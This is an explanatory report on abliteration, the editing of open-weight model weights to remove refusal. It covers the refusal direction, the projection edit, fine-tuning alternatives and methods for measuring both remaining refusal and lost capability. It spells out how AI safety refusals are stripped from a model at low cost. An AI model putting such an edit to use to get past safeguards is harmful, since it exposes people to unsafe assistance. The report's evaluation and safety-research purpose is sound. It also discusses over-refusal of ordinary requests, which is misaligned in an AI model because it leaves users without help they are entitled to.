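# What removing refusal from a language model's weights costs in capability, and how to measure it

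## Refusal, capability and edits to a model's weights

A refusal-removing edit, or abliteration, is a change to a language model's weights that suppresses refusal without ordinary retraining. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns a text into a reply. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Capability is how well the model performs a task when it attempts it. The edit is meant to change only refusal, but refusal and capability depend on the same weights, so the edit may also make the model worse at arithmetic, recalling facts or writing code.

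### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a chat model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then trains it on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, in a stage called post-training. The model learns to refuse during post-training, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues explain in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024). Some of the example conversations pair a request with a reply that declines it, and from these the model learns an implicit rule about which requests to decline.

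Developers seldom publish the examples they use to teach refusal, and models differ considerably in what they refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that one small chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, so there would be little refusal for an edit to remove. Other models refuse too much, declining harmless requests that merely look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces this over-refusal to the training itself. Alarming prompts resemble one another, so refusal learned on some of them spreads to the rest, including harmless ones. In the small model whose fine-tuning the study followed, over-refusal appeared early.

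*Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes two defences against unsafe requests. Developers can train the model to refuse them, or place a filter outside the model that blocks them before they reach it. The difference matters once the weights are public, because anyone running the model themselves can leave out the filter.

### What open weights change

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences for safety. Whoever runs the model can switch off an external filter, and further changes to the weights can undo the refusal training. The developer also cannot recall the model after releasing it. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned its users to an earlier version,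 but it cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits of the same openness. But the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, while the techniques for limiting the risks of open models were still immature.

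Many people remove refusal from open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safety behaviour, published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. An automatic classifier sorted the models. The total includes both retrained and edited models, so it indicates how widespread the aim is but gives little information about any one technique.

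### The residual stream, directions and projections

Nearly all chat models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically several thousand numbers long, which each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately, and both add their outputs to the stream. A layer can pass information to later layers only through this stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

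A direction is a vector r of length one in the space of possible stream vectors. Researchers commonly assume that models represent many concepts as directions. If one direction represents French, for example, a stream vector x that extends far along it marks the text as French. The number rᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries of r and x, measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the projection of x onto r, which is the part of x that lies along r. Subtracting the projection from x leaves a vector with no component along r.

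For example, in two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then rᵀx = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection of x onto r is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6).

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction along which the residual stream differs, on average, between harmful and harmless instructions, and then intervened on it.

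Adding the difference to the stream made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction from the stream made them produce unsafe answers instead. Together, these results are evidence that the direction contributes to refusal. If it merely accompanied refusal, adding it should not have made Gemma refuse the yoga question.

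How well removing the direction worked depended on the model and its system prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a classifier judged that Llama-2 7B without the direction bypassed refusal 79.9% of the time with no system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt, which instructs it to be safe. For Qwen 7B, the default prompt made little difference (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it). Instructions can therefore still steer at least some models towards refusal after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and they allow that it may represent something like harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name.

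### The edit and what it removes

An intervention on the stream has to run every time the model does. Changing the weights makes it permanent. The edit is

W′ = W − α r rᵀW

where W is a weight matrix whose output goes into the residual stream and W′ is its replacement. The symbol r is the refusal direction as a column of numbers, and rᵀ is the same numbers as a row. The product rᵀW records how strongly each input to the matrix pushes the output along r, so r rᵀW is the part of W that writes along r. The number α sets the strength. Because r has length one, rᵀW′ = (1 − α) rᵀW. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 0.5 the matrix writes half as much along r as before, and at α = 1 it writes nothing there. Above 1 it writes along r with the opposite sign. Arditi and colleagues use full strength, α = 1, and prove that applying the edit to every matrix that writes to the stream is equivalent to erasing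 the direction from the stream while the model runs.

At full strength, the edit removes everything that the matrix wrote along r, whether or not it relates to refusal. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) differ only along r, so both become (0.8, −0.6) and later layers can no longer distinguish them. If that difference marked a request as dangerous and also helped the model treat a doubtful claim with caution, both functions are lost. A vector that lies only partly along r loses only that part. For example, a vector whose cosine with r is 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle) keeps about 95% of its length. The harm therefore depends on how much else a model writes along r, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

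The first measurements showed little change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Scores moved by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points in the largest model that Arditi and colleagues edited from each family. But Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped consistently across the models.

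Edits also differ in rank, the number of independent directions in which a change to a matrix can alter its output. The edit above has rank one, since whatever goes into the matrix, the part that the edit takes out is a multiple of r. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews the methods that have followed it, and most of them belong to one of three families:

- One-direction edits remove a single r, in some versions after an adjustment meant to spare other content.
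- Several-direction edits remove a small set of directions, on the view that refusal takes up more than one.
- Optimised low-rank edits start from no direction at all: an algorithm fits a change of limited rank to each chosen matrix, so that its outputs for harmful requests come to resemble those for harmless ones while the outputs for harmless requests stay put.

In Young's experiments, the direction-based edits had ranks from one to six, and the optimised edit had rank 50. A higher rank gives an edit more ways to remove refusal, but also to disturb the model's other behaviour.

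Fine-tuning is the older way to remove refusal. It continues the model's ordinary training with examples of compliance or rewards for it, adjusting weights throughout the network. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its own model gpt-oss, rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell close to 0%, while the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. Removing a direction takes fewer resources. It needs no harmful answers to learn from, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.

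For measurement, the main difference is that fine-tuning can teach a model new things, while a projection only subtracts from its weights. If a model answers dangerous questions better after a projection, it most likely already had the knowledge.

### Will not and cannot

A locksmith who declines to open a stranger's door and a neighbour who has never picked a lock both leave the door shut. Persuade the locksmith and the door opens. Persuade the neighbour and it stays as it was. A language model can fail to help in either way, and an edit that removes refusal works only on the first. ("Unwilling" is shorthand here for a trained disposition to decline, with no claim about what the model wants.)

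Wallace and colleagues found that the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one biology test with free-form answers because it refused to comply, so the score did not measure what the model knew. After further training that both removed the refusals and added biology skills, it scored above the human expert baseline.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text filtered to remove material on hazardous biology. The models were not trained as chat assistants, so the safeguard was their lack of knowledge, not refusal. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

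Refusals based on what is permissible and refusals based on what the model is able to do can look alike from the outside. Von Recum and colleagues call these "should not" and "cannot" refusals, and note that most earlier classifications covered only the "should not" kind. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using six models and prompts matched in topic and wording. Each kind had its own average direction inside the model, but the two directions were related, with a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. An edit aimed at safety refusals could therefore also make a model less likely to refuse when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

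Ordinary test scores blur the distinction further, because the share of questions a model answers correctly is the share it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. Suppose a model attempts 20% of the questions on a sensitive topic and gets 90% of those right. After an edit, it attempts all of them and gets 60% right. Its score rises from 18% to 60%, but its success rate per attempt falls by 30 percentage points. Unless the newly attempted questions are harder than the old ones, the edit has reduced the model's capability.

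Safety evaluators need to distinguish refusal from inability because a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model cannot do the task. If the model refused, anyone with the weights may be able to raise the score. Developers of open models need to make the same distinction before release, when they can still act on the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a developer would ideally test such a model under the various changes that others could make to it after release.

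Capability loss also matters to users troubled by over-refusal. A nurse whose model declines ordinary questions about overdoses wants it to answer them without becoming less accurate about pharmacology. An edited model that answers every question but gets more of the doses wrong would be worse than the one that declined.

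## How to measure whether refusal is gone

To test whether an edit has removed refusal, an evaluator sends requests to the edited model, labels each response and reports the share of requests that the model refused. That share depends on what the evaluator counts as a refusal and on who or what labels the responses.

### Four outcomes

Young sorts the responses of edited models into four outcomes:

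- Degenerate output is empty, repetitive or largely unreadable text.
- In a refusal, the model declines the request.
- In complete compliance, the model answers and finishes before it reaches the length limit.
- In incomplete compliance, the model answers but hits the length limit first.

A check first removes degenerate output, and then a separate model, called the judge, labels each remaining response as a refusal or not.

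Some responses are hard to classify as refusal or compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a refusal test with 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, classifies them by whether they contain what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for an insulting limerick about a colleague. If the model writes one, the response counts as compliance, even if the model first warns at length about kindness at work, or apologises and claims that it cannot help. If the model says it would be delighted to help but only discusses the history of the limerick, the response counts as a refusal. So does a reply that the model does not know how to write limericks, although von Recum and colleagues would call this a "cannot" and not a "should not".

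Classifying repeated nonsense separately from refusal and compliance avoids two mistakes. *SORRY-Bench* counts any response without useful content as a refusal, so a model broken by an edit would seem to have kept its safety training. If nonsense counted as compliance instead, the edit would look successful.

Young detects degenerate output with simple rules. For example, a response of at least 20 words counts as degenerate if more than half of its four-word sequences are repeats, or if fewer than 15% of its words are distinct. Such rules can produce false positives. One rule flagged 162 responses for long runs of a single character, but a recheck cleared 119 of them, mostly coherent code containing long constants or ruled lines. Degenerate output made up at most 0.6% of any model's responses in the main comparison.

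"Incomplete" refers only to length. Young stopped every response at 512 tokens, and 65.8% of the edited models' non-refusing responses reached that limit. None of the four outcomes measures the quality of the help, so a vague answer that ends before the limit counts as complete compliance.

### Keywords, judges and human labels

The easiest way to label refusals is to search each response for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI". Tools that edit models commonly use these keyword counts to decide which edit worked best. But keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if it mentions that something is illegal and then explains it anyway, and it misses refusals that use words not on the list. A judge reads the whole response but can also be wrong, so both methods should be compared with human labels.

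Researchers usually report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of responses on which the labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labellers each call 80% of responses refusals. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

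In the main comparison with people, Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgments of whether a response complied or refused, and tested automatic labelling methods against them. Keyword matching reached a kappa of only 0.37, according to figures Young cites from their study. WildGuard, an openly available judge, reached 0.61, and judges fine-tuned on human labels reached about 0.81. Xie and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters could match judges on the scale of GPT-4.

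Edited models may be harder to label than ordinary ones, because an edit can remove the refusal and leave the warnings. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared two ways of labeling 900 responses that six edited models gave to harmful prompts. Keyword matching counted 72.2% of the responses as non-refusals, while a classifier with a separate label for answers with disclaimers counted 95.7%. For the edited Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 50.0% and 100.0%. Most of the responses that the two methods labeled differently were answers with disclaimers.

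Young then dropped general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the keyword list. The non-refusal rate rose to 96.8%, very close to the classifier's figure. But the shorter list flagged only 11 of the 39 responses that the classifier labelled as refusals, along with 18 others. Those 18 offset most of the 28 refusals it missed, so the two rates were close. A keyword count can therefore match a judge's refusal rate while flagging mostly different responses.

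### A test of 42 edited models

The largest comparison of keywords and judges on edited models comes from Young's 2026 study, which tested whether refusal is harder to remove from newer models. It covers five pairs of older and newer releases, one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small and two from Qwen. Four pairs have models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth, from Qwen, has models with 7 and 4 billion.

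Young applied three direction-based edits and one optimised low-rank edit to each of the eight larger models. The two small models also received a fourth direction-based edit, for a total of 42 edited models. For each one, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit. A fixed rule then took the versions under a cap on first-token KL divergence and chose the one with the fewest keyword refusals on 100 development prompts.

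The reported results come from held-out prompts, which were not used in the search or the choice. Of the 972 harmful prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection that Young helped compile. The other 350 prompts were benign. Forty-four of the harmful prompts closely matched a prompt in the collection used for the search, so Young also reported results without them. Separate prompts are necessary because a search can overfit to the prompts used to score it. The type of edit that did best on the development prompts also did best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

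Young found that keyword matching gave a refusal rate only 0.5 percentage points above WildGuard's on average, measured on the first 100 tokens of each response, which the editing tool scores. This contradicted Young's prediction that keywords would undercount refusals. One practitioner had reported such an undercount, without peer review, with keywords finding 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a judge found more than 33. But for a single model, Young's keyword and WildGuard rates differed by 7.0 points on average. The keyword rate was higher for 24 models and lower for 18, so an auditor who used keywords to compare two edited models could easily rank them in the wrong order.

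The result also depended on how much of the response the keyword search covered. Over full responses, keyword matching gave a refusal rate of 39.9%, compared with 31.5% from WildGuard. The keyword rate was 17.7 points higher than WildGuard's among responses that reached the length limit, but 1.2 points lower among those that ended before it. Long answers often contain a warning after the first 100 tokens, and WildGuard labels many of these answers as compliance.

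Keyword matching and WildGuard agreed much less often on individual responses after editing. They agreed on about 92% of full responses from the original models (kappa 0.73), but on about 72% of responses from the edited versions of the larger models (kappa 0.40). WildGuard agreed much more closely with another judge model, Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.90 on the originals and 0.82 after editing.

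This favours the judges but does not prove them right, because two judges can make the same errors. No human checked the labels in the 2026 study, and nobody had validated WildGuard on the outputs of edited models. WildGuard also comes from the developer of the OLMo models, whose training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. Young repeated the OLMo comparison with Qwen3Guard and found a similar result. To settle the remaining doubt, Young suggests that people label about 100 responses per model pair on which the automatic methods disagree and about 50 on which they agree.

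Judges agree less about harm than about refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, found that two judges agreed about refusal on 97.9% of 2,376 Gemini responses (κ = 0.955). But in the study's pilot, replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. Young's data show a similar gap. Of the larger edited models' responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals, a HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% harmful and WildGuard labelled 55.8% harmful. A rate of harmful compliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used, and it is not interchangeable with the share of prompts that a model did not refuse.

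### How much refusal remained

By WildGuard's labels, the ten original models refused between 55.7% and 89.9% of the harmful prompts, and the edited versions refused between 0.6% and 90.1%. Both extremes after editing were versions of Gemma-4-31B. The optimised edit removed almost all of its refusals, while one of the direction-based edits removed none. An auditor who tried only that direction-based edit would have concluded that the model was highly resistant to having its refusals removed.

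The table gives the change in refusal from the older to the newer model of each pair, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B to Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
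| Mistral-Small-2409 to Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The clearest increase in difficulty was in the OLMo pair, where both models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one refused far more often after direction-based edits. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused much more often than the older one before editing, yet the edits brought both to about the same level. The column for unedited models is needed to distinguish a model that is harder to edit from one that refused more to begin with.

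The choice of prompts can also determine the result. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points lower on prompts from the public test sets. The +4.7 in the table is the average of these two differences, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind.

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused less than the best version from the study's own search. For Qwen3.8-27B, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the published model and 14.0% for the study's version. The refusal left after one search is therefore an upper bound on what a more determined attempt would leave.

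All figures are based on one response per prompt, with the model always choosing the most probable next token and any reasoning mode switched off. Sampling tokens at random, as many applications do, can change how often a model refuses even if its weights don't change.

### Variation between runs

The search for an edit starts with random guesses determined by a number called a seed, so a different seed can lead to a different edit and a different refusal rate for the same model and method. Young repeated all ten searches for the small Qwen pair with a second seed. The refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. After the optimised edit, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed and 0.0 points more with the second.

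Ordinary error bars do not capture this variation. With 972 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for a refusal rate is at most about 3 points either way, but it reflects only the choice of prompts, with the edited model held fixed. Young estimated from the repeated searches that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. For the difference between two separately edited models, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 13 points. A gap of 5 points between two edited models, each from a single run, is therefore weak evidence that one method removes more refusal than the other.

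Young ran each edit of the larger models only once, so the estimate of their run-to-run variation assumes that they vary as much as the small ones. On that assumption, 5 of the 16 differences between older and newer models (one for each of the four edits in each larger pair) were more than twice the standard deviation. The variation may shrink when a refusal rate is close to 0% or 100%. Among the pair-level changes in the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stood out from run-to-run variation whether or not Young allowed for this. Three of the repeated searches used a smaller batch size, and excluding them lowers the standard deviation to 7.2 points.

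Differences between types of edit were more stable. Across both seeds, the type of edit accounted for 94% of the variance in refusal rates for one of the small models and 88% for the other.

### Refusal of harmless requests

Over-refusal, measured on the 350 benign prompts, fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the edit of Gemma-4-31B that had also failed to reduce refusal of harmful prompts. The search rewarded edits for reducing refusals of harmful prompts and for keeping the first token on harmless prompts close to the original model's. It did not reward fewer refusals of harmless prompts, so the drop in over-refusal suggests that the edits weakened refusal in general, not only refusal of harmful requests.

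An evaluator should report both the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which indicates how much of the safeguard remains, and the over-refusal rate, which indicates how often the model refuses ordinary questions. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones. One edit lowers these rates to 10% and 2%, and another lowers them to 88% and 2%. The over-refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish the two edits. The refusal rate on harmful prompts alone makes the second edit look like a failure, even though it removes most refusals of benign questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and leaves most of the safeguard in place.

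## How to measure lost capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The capability change after an edit is the edited model's score on a benchmark minus the original model's score. If the original model answers 70.0% of the questions correctly and the edited model answers 68.5%, the change is −1.5 percentage points. Some studies also report the change as a percentage of the original score, which gives a larger number. A fall from 70.9% to 52.1% is 18.8 percentage points, or 26.5% of the original score.

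The difference between the two models' scores isolates the effect of the edit only if nothing else differs between the two runs. Both models need the same questions, instructions, worked examples, method of choosing each token, numerical precision and limit on answer length. The developer's published score for the original model is therefore a poor baseline, because the developer may have used different prompts or let the model reason for longer.

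An edited model can run with different settings from the original without anyone noticing. When Young re-scored edited versions of Gemma-2-27B for the 2026 study, their first-token KL divergence (a measure of how far the probabilities for the first token of an answer differ from the original's) was between 0.40 and 0.49. Their settings file was missing one line, so they ran without a cap on attention scores that the original used. Restoring the line, with the weights unchanged, lowered the divergence to between 0.07 and 0.11, so most of the apparent damage had come from the setting. The benchmark runs used other software, which applied the cap to both the original and the edited versions.

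### What each benchmark detects

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, with four options each. Evaluators often score it by likelihood, comparing the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The answer counts as correct if the right letter has the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A lower score after the edit suggests that the edit has damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to use that knowledge to choose between options.

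GSM8K's problems take several steps of arithmetic. The model writes out its working, and the software compares the final number with the correct one. Misread problems, wrong steps and calculation slips can each lower the score, which doesn't show which of them occurred. Faulty working that happens to end in the right number counts as correct.

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required format. Young used strict scoring, in which a response passes only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. An edit that makes a model chattier could lower this score without affecting the model's knowledge. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a false response can follow every instruction.

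HumanEval and MBPP test coding ability by having the model write a program for each problem and running it against test cases. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which the model's first attempt passes all the tests. One wrong symbol can make a program fail, so these benchmarks can pick up small errors. They cover short, self-contained programs, so they give little information about work on a large codebase.

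### Why long answers can expose more damage

A likelihood score changes only when a different letter becomes the most probable. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 80%, and an edit reduces this to 40%, with the other three options at 30%, 20% and 10%. The model is much less certain, but its answer still counts as correct.

In a long answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. It then gets the whole problem right 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% of the time. If an edit lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the model gets the whole problem right only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 73.7% of the time, a drop of about 17 points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, so real losses may be smaller.

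In Young's 2025 comparison of editing methods, one edit of Yi-1.5-9B lowered its MMLU score by 1.6 points and its GSM8K score by 18.8. But the study used strict matching for GSM8K, which accepts the final number only in the expected format, so some of the 18.8-point drop could reflect a change in how the model presented its answers rather than worse arithmetic. The same method changed Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by only 0.2 points, which suggests that a large arithmetic loss is worth checking for but is not a regular result of editing.

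### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this variation. For n questions and a share p of correct answers, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If a model solves 70% of them, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,319) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either way. A change of 0.3 points is about four problems, which is no evidence of loss. It doesn't show that the edit was harmless either, because a real loss of 1 point could easily produce the same result.

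In the 2025 comparison, Young reported standard errors of about 0.4 points for MMLU and 1.2 to 1.4 points for GSM8K, which has far fewer questions. Running the full benchmarks on one model with 7 billion parameters took four to six hours on a graphics processor, which is one reason studies of many models often use subsets. Young's 2026 study used the five benchmarks below. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. In this study, the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing, so MMLU-Pro also tested long answers. The standard errors in the last column are calculated with the formula.

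| Benchmark | Questions | Answer limit (tokens) | Value of one question (pp) | Standard error at 70% correct (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 512 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 541 | 1,280 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1,024 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | 1,024 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

A 3-point drop means five more failed problems on HumanEval and 30 more wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, so it is much weaker evidence of lost capability on HumanEval.

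Like the confidence intervals for refusal rates, these standard errors leave out the variation between runs of a search.

### Counting the answers that changed

The formula above treats each score separately, but both models answer the same questions. A paired test ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong, because they carry no information about which model is better. A question is lost if only the original model got it right, and gained if only the edited model did.

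Take two edits, each tested on 1,000 questions:

- Edit A loses 40 questions and gains 30.
- Edit B loses 15 questions and gains 5.

Both edits lower the score by 1.0 point. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if every changed answer had been equally likely to become right or wrong. Edit A made 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, which gives a probability of about 0.28. Edit B made 15 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, which gives about 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only edit B's loss is statistically significant.

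A confidence interval gives more information than the test alone. With b questions lost and c gained out of n, the standard error of the change is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a 95% interval of −2.6 to +0.6 points for edit A and −1.9 to −0.1 for edit B. The change for edit A is not significant, but the interval does not rule out a loss of 2 points, which could matter to users. If the two scores had been compared as if they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2 points at around 70% correct, too large to detect either loss.

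The counts also show how much an edit disturbed the model. Edit A switched 70 answers between right and wrong, and edit B switched only 20. An edit that lost 100 questions and gained 100 would leave the score unchanged, even though it changed the outcome on a fifth of the test. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts along with the change in score.

Published work on edited models seldom includes paired tests of capability. In the 2026 study, Young ran them on four additional edited models, but treated the benchmark changes of the 42 main models as descriptive and warned that differences of 1 or 2 points were within the noise.

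### Removing a random direction for comparison

If a benchmark score falls by 2 points after an edit removes the refusal direction, the model may have lost something it wrote along that direction, or removing any direction may lower the score by that much. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can remove a random direction from the same weights in the same way and run the benchmark again.

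Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ran this control on six models. They were mainly studying whether a model can recognise that someone else wrote the opening words of its previous reply, and they needed to know whether their edits had damaged the models' general capability. They sampled 1,000 MMLU questions, let each model generate up to four tokens per question, and took the first A, B, C or D as the answer.

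| Model | Original score (%) | Change after removing the refusal direction (pp) | Change after removing a random direction (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Removing a random direction never changed a score by more than 0.6 points, so the operation itself did little measurable harm on this test. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores of five of the models by no more than 0.7 points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so changes this small could easily be noise.

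The result for Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret. Its score fell by 2.1 points when the refusal direction was removed and stayed level when a random one was, as we would expect if the refusal direction carried something useful. But the table gives only total scores, so we can't tell whether the drop is statistically significant. A net loss of 21 questions would be significant if about 100 answers had switched between right and wrong, but not if 200 had. There is also a fair chance that one result out of six would stand out by luck.

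Removing a random direction is an imperfect control. A model may write much more along its refusal direction than along a random one, so removing the refusal direction can change the weights more. The comparison then can't separate the effect of what the direction carries from the effect of a larger change. A stricter control would also match the size of the change. An edit that removes several directions needs a control that removes as many, and an optimised low-rank edit needs a random change of the same rank and size. Since one random direction might be unusually harmless or harmful, it is better to test several and report the spread of results.

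### What an unchanged MMLU score leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues found no refusal direction for Gemma-3-12B that met their limit on divergence from the original model. They concluded that removing the direction had also removed much of the model's harmless behaviour. MMLU did not detect this loss, as the edited model scored 0.1 points higher than the original.

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss lost capability, partly because each answer is a single token. A model can still choose the right letter after it has become worse at writing a proof, following a format or finishing a program. The MMLU score is also an average over 57 subjects. If they were all the same size, a 30-point loss in one subject would lower the total by only 0.5 points. Guessing hides some of the loss too. A model that forgot the answers to 4% of the questions and guessed among the four options would still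 get a quarter of them right on average, so its score would drop by 3 points instead of 4.

When Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models' weights, accuracy on TruthfulQA consistently fell while MMLU scores barely changed. An unchanged MMLU score is evidence that the model can still pick correct answers to exam questions, but arithmetic, coding and truthfulness have to be tested separately.

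### Scoring faults that look like gains or losses

Most scoring software counts a refusal as a wrong answer because it finds no correct answer in the text. An edit can therefore raise the score by making the model answer more questions, even if it gets a smaller share of them right. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can also label refusals on the capability benchmark and compare the original and edited models only on questions both answered. Likelihood scoring mostly avoids the problem, since the software reads the probabilities of the four answer letters even when the model would have refused.

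Unfinished answers, by contrast, lower the score. If an edit makes a model wordier, more of its GSM8K solutions will hit the 512-token limit before they reach the final number, and the software will count them as wrong. This matters to anyone who uses the same limit, but it is not a loss of arithmetic ability. A second run with a longer limit would show how many of the cut-off solutions would have been correct. Empty answers need a separate count because a wrong setting can cause them as easily as damage to the model can.

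The step that extracts the answer from the text can fail as well. In the 2026 study, the standard evaluation software dropped the first word of every MBPP program, so every program failed and both the original and edited models scored zero. Anyone who looked only at the change in score would have concluded that the edit had not reduced coding ability. Young fixed the fault and re-scored the saved answers. Evaluators should therefore check the raw scores, compare the original model's scores with others' results, and keep the answers so that they can re-score them.

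Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can also affect a model's answers. If the evaluator runs the original model at 16 bits per weight and the edited one at 4, the difference in score combines the effects of the edit and the rounding. Young's 2025 comparison ran all its benchmarks at 8 bits. This treats both models equally, but the change in score at full precision could be somewhat larger or smaller. The 2026 study used 16-bit weights throughout.

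### Averages and many comparisons

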